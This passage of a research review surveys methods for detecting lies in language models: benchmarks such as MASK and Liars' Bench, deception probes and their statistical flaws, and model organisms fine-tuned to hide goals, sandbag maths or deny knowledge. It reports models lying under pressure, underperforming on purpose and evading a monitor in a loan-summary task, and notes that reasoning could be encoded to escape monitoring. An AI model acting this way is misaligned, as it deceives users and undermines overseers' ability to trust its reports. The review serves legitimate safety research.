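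After preference training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers interpret this as growing indifference to truth, but a shift in the model's threshold for claiming "true" can also raise the index. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model claims "true" whenever its belief is above a threshold, its claims depend entirely on its beliefs. Yet the index is 0.13 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.62 with a threshold of 0.05. If the model always says "true", the index is undefined because μ₀ doesn't exist. The fall in the odds ratio suggests that more than a shifted threshold was involved, but the index can't show how much more.

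On another set of scenarios, Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, although their formula would give 0.52. All six pairs of values in that table fit the formula if the printed correlations are divided by ten. The p-value of 0.649 also suggests a correlation close to zero, which leaves its sign in doubt. A correlation of −0.48 would mean that the model's claims tended to contradict its measured beliefs, while −0.048 would mean that the two were almost unrelated. These scenarios all contained bad news about the product, so the beliefs may have varied too little to reveal a relationship.

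The shopping experiment is still some of the clearest evidence that preference training can make a model's claims diverge from facts in its prompt. The evidence is strongest when the prompt says that the feature is absent. If the prompt doesn't specify the feature, an unfounded "yes" doesn't necessarily contradict the model's knowledge.

### Grammar a model can't report

Hu and Levy's comparison of direct probabilities with prompted answers can also be run before and after tuning. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) did this in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ by one inflection, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". The model passes the direct test if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the prompted test, the prompt contains both sentences and the model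 must answer "1" or "2".

They define the "inarticulate gap" as a tuned model's accuracy on the direct test minus its accuracy when asked. The same subtraction gives a gap for the base model. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for the largest model they tested in each family:

| Model | Base gap | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 5.4 |
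| Qwen 3 30B | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | −6.2 |

The base Llama model had a larger gap than the tuned version, so testing only the tuned model could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that tuning hid its grammatical knowledge. Across languages, the two models' gaps had a rank correlation of 0.603, so a language's rank in one model accounts for about 36% of the variation in its rank in the other. Chen and Jumelet conclude that the problem begins in pretraining. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, however, because direct accuracy is near 50% in languages that neither model has learned well, which leaves no room for a gap in either.

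The question format may also cause some of the gap, because a bias towards answering "1" lowers accuracy just as a bias towards YES does. Chen and Jumelet balanced the position of the right answer, which stops a biased model from scoring well by luck but doesn't correct the bias.

Gemma 4 shows how a chat template can make a model appear to have lost knowledge. On the direct test, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.1% after tuning. Of all the sentence pairs, 14.5% went from right to wrong and only 2.9% went from wrong to right. Yet when the model was asked to pick the right sentence, its accuracy fell by just two points, to 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet scored the base model on plain sentences and the tuned model on the same sentences inside its chat template, where an isolated sentence is unusual. Since the tuned model could still answer correctly when asked, much of the apparent loss may come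 from that context. The pairs it lost were mostly ones on which the base model had a smaller margin, which is as consistent with a disturbance that changes close calls as with forgetting.

### Telling suppression from forgetting and format

Suppose a base model answers that the capital of New Zealand is Wellington, and its tuned version, prompted through a chat template, answers Auckland. The easiest check is to give the tuned model the same plain-text prompt, with the same worked examples, that the base model received. If it now answers Wellington, tuning didn't erase the fact. If the chat template disturbs the model's answers in general, accuracy should fall on all sorts of questions. If the model has instead learned to answer certain questions differently when it acts as an assistant, the errors should cluster on those questions. Only the second pattern would be evidence that tuning taught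 the model to withhold information.

If the tuned model says "Auckland" in both formats, researchers can look at its margins and activations. The base model's probe is a good place to start because it wasn't fitted to the tuned model, but researchers can also fit a new one in case tuning moved the information. If neither probe ranks Wellington first, but patching in activations from the base model restores the right answer, the tuned model has probably lost or overwritten the fact while keeping the ability to use it. If either probe ranks Wellington first but fails on facts the base model never knew, the information has probably survived.

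Information that survives tuning counts as suppressed only if a change made by tuning keeps it out of the answer. To show this, researchers would have to find the change, reverse it and get "Wellington" back without disturbing unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues come close with their opinion heads, because switching off a few of them restored many right answers with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. But the model there seems to have retrieved the wrong answer from the start, so a successful reversal doesn't show that it had retrieved the right answer but output another.

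## Testing the methods on models made to say what they do not believe

If a model answers "Auckland" and a probe ranks "Wellington" higher, we can't tell whether the probe has detected a lie unless we know what the model believed. To measure how well a method detects lies, researchers need statements that a model makes but believes are false, along with honest statements for comparison. Models seldom lie on their own, so researchers usually have to make them lie.

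Researchers can make a model say what it does not believe by prompting it or by fine-tuning it. With prompting, they check what the model says under neutral conditions, then instruct it to deceive or give it a reason to. Its weights stay the same, so it probably still believes what it did before, but a detector may respond to the prompt rather than to the lie. Fine-tuning a model to hide something produces a model organism, which lies without a prompt that a detector could respond to, but the training may have changed what it believes as well as what it says.

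### Neutral questions and pressure prompts

*The MASK Benchmark* uses the prompting approach on 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about it three times without pressure and, for yes/no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief. Separately, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim, for example in a press statement. Another language model identifies which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares the results.

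The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. A model that wrongly believes a rate was below 5% but claims under pressure that it was above 5% counts as lying, even though its claim is true. The pressure prompts avoid obvious fiction and phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which could change the belief itself.

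The share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, so evasive replies and missing beliefs raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so in at least 27% of cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaded the question, refused or had no belief to contradict.

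Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of that fall could come from the scoring, because a model without a stable belief can't count as lying, and larger models hold stable beliefs more often.

The researchers also labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels for lying matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. If the hand labels are right, even a perfect lie detector would be marked wrong on about one example in seven when tested against the automated labels.

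### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Prompting can also supply training data for a detector. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They wanted to detect an intention to deceive rather than a false sentence, so they excluded the last five tokens of the statement. The remaining text usually stops before it shows whether the blue whale is the "largest" or the "smallest" mammal.

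Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the honest replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. Because the probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, the threshold should have been the 99th percentile of the honest replies' averages.

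This can cause too many false alarms. Suppose 98 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two honest replies have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens have high scores, so the 99th percentile is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags both short replies, which is 2% of the replies instead of the intended 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

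The probe also does much worse on some kinds of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. With the original instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

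Over ten datasets, the original instructions averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the test results, which inflates the figure. They recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception, which would require someone monitoring a model to know in advance which kind to expect.

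### Falsehoods told in character

When a lie-inducing prompt differs from the honest one, a probe can score well by recognising the prompt rather than detecting the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions as 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with reality, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Whether a falsehood told in character is a lie depends on the definition, and this study counts it as one if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

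The 8,916 responses form pairs, each with a correct answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. The researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt would not reveal which answer was true. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when the prompts were identical.

Three further tests looked for what the probes had learned instead of truth:

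- Compliance: the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.
- Likelihood: the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.

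In each test, a probe that follows the unwanted property ranks the answers in the wrong order. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, plus examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false role-play answers better than the other probes. But they designed it after discovering these weaknesses, so we don't yet know how well it would work against a weakness they hadn't anticipated.

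### Denying knowledge

Wording can mislead a detector as easily as a prompt can. The clearest case comes from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. In one dataset, the harm-pressure knowledge report, the researchers first establish that a model can answer a question about a hazardous subject such as biosecurity. They then ask the model, in a harmful context, whether it knows the answer, so a model that says no is lying.

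Nothing in the transcript distinguishes these lies from an honest "I don't know". A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect these lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six types of probe on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, each at two depths. Five of the six had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on part of the same dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95, so the model's activations did differ between the lies and the honest answers.

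That high score still doesn't show that a probe can detect hidden knowledge. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted how often Llama 3.3 70B's replies denied knowing the answer. Denials made up 125 of its 139 lies (89.9%) but only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies (6.75%), because most honest replies claimed to know the answer. A score of 1 for every denial and 0 for every other reply therefore has an AUROC of

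0.5 + (0.899 − 0.068)/2 = 0.916.

This score does not depend on the activations or on whether the model knows anything. A probe that reaches 0.916 on the full dataset may have learned only to recognise the words of a denial.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. The questions come from WMDP, a collection about dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked it using a model without safety refusals, which flagged wrong, ambiguous or missing answers in about 30% of the questions. In a related Liars' Bench dataset, where models choose an answer, the checker disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest replies. A model that repeatedly gives an answer wrongly marked as correct hasn't shown that it knows the right one. The checker makes mistakes too, though the researchers found a similar error rate when they inspected some of the WMDP questions themselves.

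### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," so that wording could not reveal which were lies. For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They first tried a direction based on role-play, calculated by subtracting the average activations for honest characters from those for deceptive ones. It scored 0.912 on the full dataset but 0.721 on the identical replies, where the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored at least 0.733.

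The researchers then built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies. They used 60 general questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, about private or unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denials as the model's reply. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Because both sets have the same replies, the direction can't depend on how a reply is worded.

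| Model | Knowledge direction, AUROC | Threshold for the top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction did better than nearly all random directions on Llama and Mistral, but only barely did so on Qwen. It did not on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence. The evidence is modest even for Llama, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.728 to 0.852 and a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored about the same (0.779).

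The identical sentences also answer different questions, so the lies and honest denials may differ in subject or difficulty. Al Zami and colleagues say their result is consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows but doesn't prove that it does.

Another test used models fine-tuned to know a user's gender but deny knowing it. As before, both the lies and the honest replies are denials. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the Llama version, just above the random threshold of 0.824, and 0.440 on the Mistral version, far below its threshold of 0.765.

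The researchers also set a separate threshold for each dataset, so that only 1% of its honest replies would trigger a false alarm, and counted how many lies each detector caught. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

### Models trained to hide something

The gender models follow earlier work that goes back at least to Mallen and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. Probes trained on the Alice prompts could often recover the right answer from the activations on the Bob prompts. This was early evidence that a model trained to give wrong answers can still represent the right ones. But a model might learn to answer in two ways without representing that the answers for Bob are false.

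The same doubt applies to many later models. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Developers had often checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of these organisms are fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Before this fine-tuning, it answered 4 of 22 audit questions with false confessions, such as claiming to have a hidden objective.

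The researchers made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Between them, the organisms have seven hidden behaviours, including inventing academic citations, doing badly on maths questions in English, and assuming that the user is a woman or a man. To create each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's responses, including its reasoning. Another model made small corrections to these responses, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected versions without the system prompt.

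One model organism, for example, "knows" that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, so their method for confirming a lie is itself a kind of lie detector. They had also trained the model on such reasoning, so they checked whether the belief affected other tasks. On new questions where gender mattered indirectly, the Qwen 3.5 organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time and the Qwen 3.6 organisms did so 78% of the time. An older organism trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time. The maths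 organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The study compared four detectors:

- The reasoning judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The instruction probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
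- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it has just lied. Its training examples come from questions about which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. A classifier uses the yes-minus-no margin on each one, on the theory that a model answers such questions differently after lying.

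For the prompted lies, the researchers selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 honest prompts and one of 64 prompts that induced a lie. They tested 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They measured the four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index.

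The results were much worse on the organisms. The table gives medians for prompted lies by the original Qwen models and for lies by the organisms made from them. Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector for each organism, so probes that no longer matched their models can't explain the drop.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
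|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy on the organisms was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. Part of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. If scores for lies and for honest replies were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. That is still well below 0.85, so the probe also became worse at ranking lies above honest replies.

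To find out whether fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers used a system prompt to give the original models the gender behaviour. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so they seem to work poorly on this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the fine-tuned models.

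The reasoning judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had discarded lies where that reasoning didn't reveal the belief. The score therefore shows that a judge can usually find evidence when the reasoning contains it, but not how the judge would do on a model that lies without writing about it.

### Higher scores on hidden goals

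A later study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), got much better results with probes on seven of the same organisms and added an eighth of its own. It asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial counted as a lie if the organism had that goal, and as honest if the goal belonged to another organism. The main probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms.

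This looks like a contradiction of the earlier study, but the two differ in almost every part of the test:

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 13, from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | 8, all from Qwen 3.6 |
| Probe training data | simple facts or questions about cities, with instructions to be honest or to lie | 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds |
| Activations | one layer | six layers, over the last user message and reply |
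| Honest comparison | questions about behaviours the organism lacks | denials of hidden goals the organism lacks |
| Median AUROC of the probes | 0.75 | 0.908 |

It is fair to compare the two AUROCs in the last row with each other, but not to compare the later study's AUROCs with the earlier study's balanced accuracy of 0.52 or 0.65.

The larger training set is one plausible reason for the remaining gap. The lies in this set contradict something stated earlier in the transcript, so labeling them doesn't require knowing what a particular model believes. About three-quarters of the transcripts also contain a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which resembles the final test. The probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. The researchers insert "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the follow-up question, and the score is the difference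 between the probe's outputs in the two cases.

The selection of test cases may have helped too. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a reasoning judge flagged and honest denials that it didn't. This probably removed some wrong labels, but it may also have removed the harder cases. The results suggest that better probes can do well on at least some of these organisms. They therefore don't conflict with the earlier finding that the older probes fail on them.

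These results don't show that the activations reveal more than the output does. The models denied their goals in words, but after a follow-up question, the margin between their output probabilities for admitting and denying a lie separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did. The median AUROC was 0.913 for the margin and 0.908 for the probe. In a 2026 lie-detection competition that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the winner of the track with access to activations also relied on the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript.

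Another test in the study used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten tries. The researchers then hinted at a different answer, as if from an answer key, and labeled the reply a lie if the model switched. Both the probe and the model's own margin scored close to perfect for Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. But a hint from an answer key can change what a model believes, which the MASK prompts try to avoid. One of the follow-up questions also asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, so a high score may show only that the model could tell where its answer came from.

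The probe's main failure among the hidden goals was on the organism that underperforms at maths, where its AUROC was 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it, so the denial would be sincere and the low score correct. The probe could also need a visible example to work, because the lies it was trained on all contradict something in the transcript.

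Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own organism to promote a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. For those customers, the probe separated the organism's false denials of this goal from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false ones at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the organism still denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers again suggest that the model may believe its denial, because they trained it to behave like the original model with free users.

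## What it would take to show that a model knowingly misrepresents

The Bird Labs organism gives enterprise customers and free users the same false denial, but it may be lying only to the enterprise customers. Researchers can't tell from the denial alone, because whether it is a lie depends on what the model believes as it answers. To show that a model knowingly misrepresents something, they have to establish what it believes at that point and how that belief affects its answer.

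### Four conditions

Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of New Zealand is Auckland. The answer is a knowing misrepresentation if it meets four conditions:

- The statement is false by the model's lights. The model sincerely presents it as true, and it contradicts what the model takes to be true.
- The model holds the contrary belief, that the capital is Wellington. Doubt about Auckland isn't enough.
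- The belief is active while the model answers, and not only in some other conversation.
- The belief helps to explain the answer. A model that would have said "Auckland" whatever it believed fails this condition.

Strategic deception also requires the model to intend for someone to believe the falsehood. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe replies that seem to lack this intent. They gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses from a user who asked for a single letter and claimed that the right answer would help to make a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then said that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have known that the letter was wrong, but if it had wanted the user to rely on the answer, it probably would not have revealed what it was doing.

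Researchers disagree about what counts as a lie. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic counts any statement that the model believes is false, without requiring intent to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't require intent either, but call such statements "knowing falsehoods". *The MASK Benchmark* requires an intent to make the listener believe the statement, though its scoring only compares statements with beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as requiring both deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour.

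*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls output deceptive if it contradicts a truth available from the training data or the prompt, and if a trusting listener who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. This definition requires neither belief nor intent, so an honest mistake could meet it if the error happened to be useful.

Researchers also disagree about when the belief has to be active. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, and note that some earlier work accepted a contrary belief from any context. von Klinski and colleagues judge even role-play by what the ordinary assistant believes, because users see the same falsehood either way. A flat-earther character's claim is therefore a lie by their definition, but Cooney and colleagues would count it as one only if the ordinary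 belief is still active during the role-play.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe that disagrees with a model's answer is evidence of a contrary belief only if the internal state it reads works like a belief. Liu and colleagues point out that even a confident disagreement does not show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

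The first is accuracy, meaning that the state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. A correctness probe tends to do well here because researchers train it on correct answers. But this training requires settled facts, whose truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online, so the probe may be detecting those instead. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of one earlier type of probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training on correct answers is also a problem when the model is mistaken, because a probe that finds the truth in those cases has not found what the model believes.

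Coherence requires the state to give paraphrases the same verdict, and to give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. Its verdict on a combination, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", should also fit its verdicts on the parts. Probes' failure on negated sentences counts against them here too. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Passing these tests doesn't prove belief, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be nearly coherent.

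Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction separating true from false can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA also did poorly on other datasets, although training on several datasets helped. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard because better methods might find a uniform state that simple linear probes miss.

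The last standard is that the model should use the state to decide what to output, as it would use a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should stop recommending one. Correctness probes have had mixed results on such tests. Jang and colleagues changed a model's verdicts by steering along their probe's direction, but Tiwari and colleagues found features that strongly affected a probe's score and had little effect on the answers.

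Lying makes it harder to test whether a model uses a belief, because honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs but can use the same belief to produce opposite answers. It therefore makes sense to test this on related tasks where the model has no reason to lie. For example, a model that believes Wellington is the capital of New Zealand should address a letter to the country's parliament there, even if it tells a particular user that the capital is Auckland.

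Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation. This matters for lie detection because a belief measured before a prompt may no longer be active after it.

### Habit or tactic

Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They adapt a framework from research on animals:

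- Passive deception is a fixed property of the deceiver. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does.
- Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but as a reflex or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened.
- Tactical deception is an action taken because of its effect on what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold.

The hard cases could be either habit or tactic. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, habit is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues think habit also explains the behaviour of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

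Smith and colleagues discuss a harder example, in which a model summarises loan applications and a second copy of it makes the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. They expect the second explanation to be right, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries alone can't show which it is.

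To investigate whether a model makes a false statement to mislead a listener, researchers can change the prompt to show that the listener already knows the truth. A model that was trying to mislead should then have less reason to make the statement, while one that made it out of habit is more likely to repeat it. This test only works if the model treats the new prompt as a real situation.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

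One of the MASK prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins.

MASK would score this reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the descriptive passages show that Gemini treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. A novelist who writes dialogue for a lying guard knows the guard's words are false but isn't trying to deceive the reader. In terms of the four conditions, Gemini may have had the contrary fact available, and that fact may explain the reply, but it's doubtful that Gemini sincerely asserted anything.

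Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models mostly described them as implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher, but rarely did so for prompts from real users. These answers show that the model can recognise the scenes as artificial when asked, but not that it had done so while playing the guard.

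Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. By contrast, when they told Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always dropped the character and identified itself correctly. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the false claim was sincere.

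They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because it dropped the role more easily when told to "pretend" to be Qwen than when told "you are Qwen". That difference doesn't rule out obedience, because an obedient model could treat "you are Qwen" as an instruction that stays in force and "pretend" as a game that the user may end.

These cases are difficult partly because of what Smith and colleagues mean by a belief. They say a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does, and they don't require a matching internal state. Such predictions also depend on what the system wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, but there is no similar consensus about what language models want. In an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so when two of them conflict, no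 other behavior shows which one it believes.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient by itself.

| Workaround | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to elicit than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes |
| Label examples from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Any deception that the model doesn't write about gets the label "honest" |
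| Fine-tune a known belief into a model | Researchers choose what the model will hide | They still have to check that it holds the belief |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | Realistic behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Rely on detectors to generalise from simple cases | This has worked in other areas of machine learning | There are no confirmed strategic cases to test them on |

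Role-play remains a problem for the first workaround. If a model knows that a scene is fictional, one could argue either that everything it says in character is a knowing falsehood, even when the character is telling the truth, or that fiction isn't false at all. A falsehood detector also misses deception by true but misleading statements, which Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly leave out.

Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence than it is now. Future models might do more of their reasoning without writing it down, encode it so that a monitor can't read it, or stop reasoning in natural language.

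Researchers can try to instil a belief by fine-tuning a model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that this works only sometimes, and is especially likely to fail if the claim is implausible. They see more promise in beliefs that affect other tasks, as in the models trained to hide what they know about a user's gender.

They wrote in 2025 that current models might not deceive strategically at all on realistic tasks. That is harder to assume now. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a security incident report that the AI Security Institute published in August 2026 as an example of models socially engineering real people to advance their objectives. But someone would still have to establish what the model believed before using such an incident to test a lie detector.

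### Tests that contain only detectable lies

Before researchers can label a model's statement a lie, they have to confirm what the model believes. Any method that confirms a hidden belief is already a way to detect the lie, which Cooney and colleagues describe as a form of circularity. People who build test models can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies. In 60 cases, its written reasoning reveals that it believes otherwise, so the researchers keep those and discard the other 40. A detector catches 54 of the 60, a detection rate of 90%. If it would have caught only 4 of the 40 discarded lies, its rate on all 100 would be 58%, but the researchers could not know this.

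A partial remedy is to confirm the model's belief from one source and give the detector a different source. Cooney and colleagues' use of written reasoning favoured their reasoning judge. It may have favoured the other detectors too, because a lie worked out in written reasoning could leave clearer traces in the model's activations.

Researchers can also use what Hollinsworth and colleagues call "contextual" lies, which contradict a fact given in the conversation. But this assumes that the model accepted the prompt as true, and the White House scene shows that this is uncertain. A hidden goal that a model acquired in training may also never appear in the transcript.

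### Two hopes for lie detectors

How much the circularity matters depends on what people want to use a detector for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about its beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

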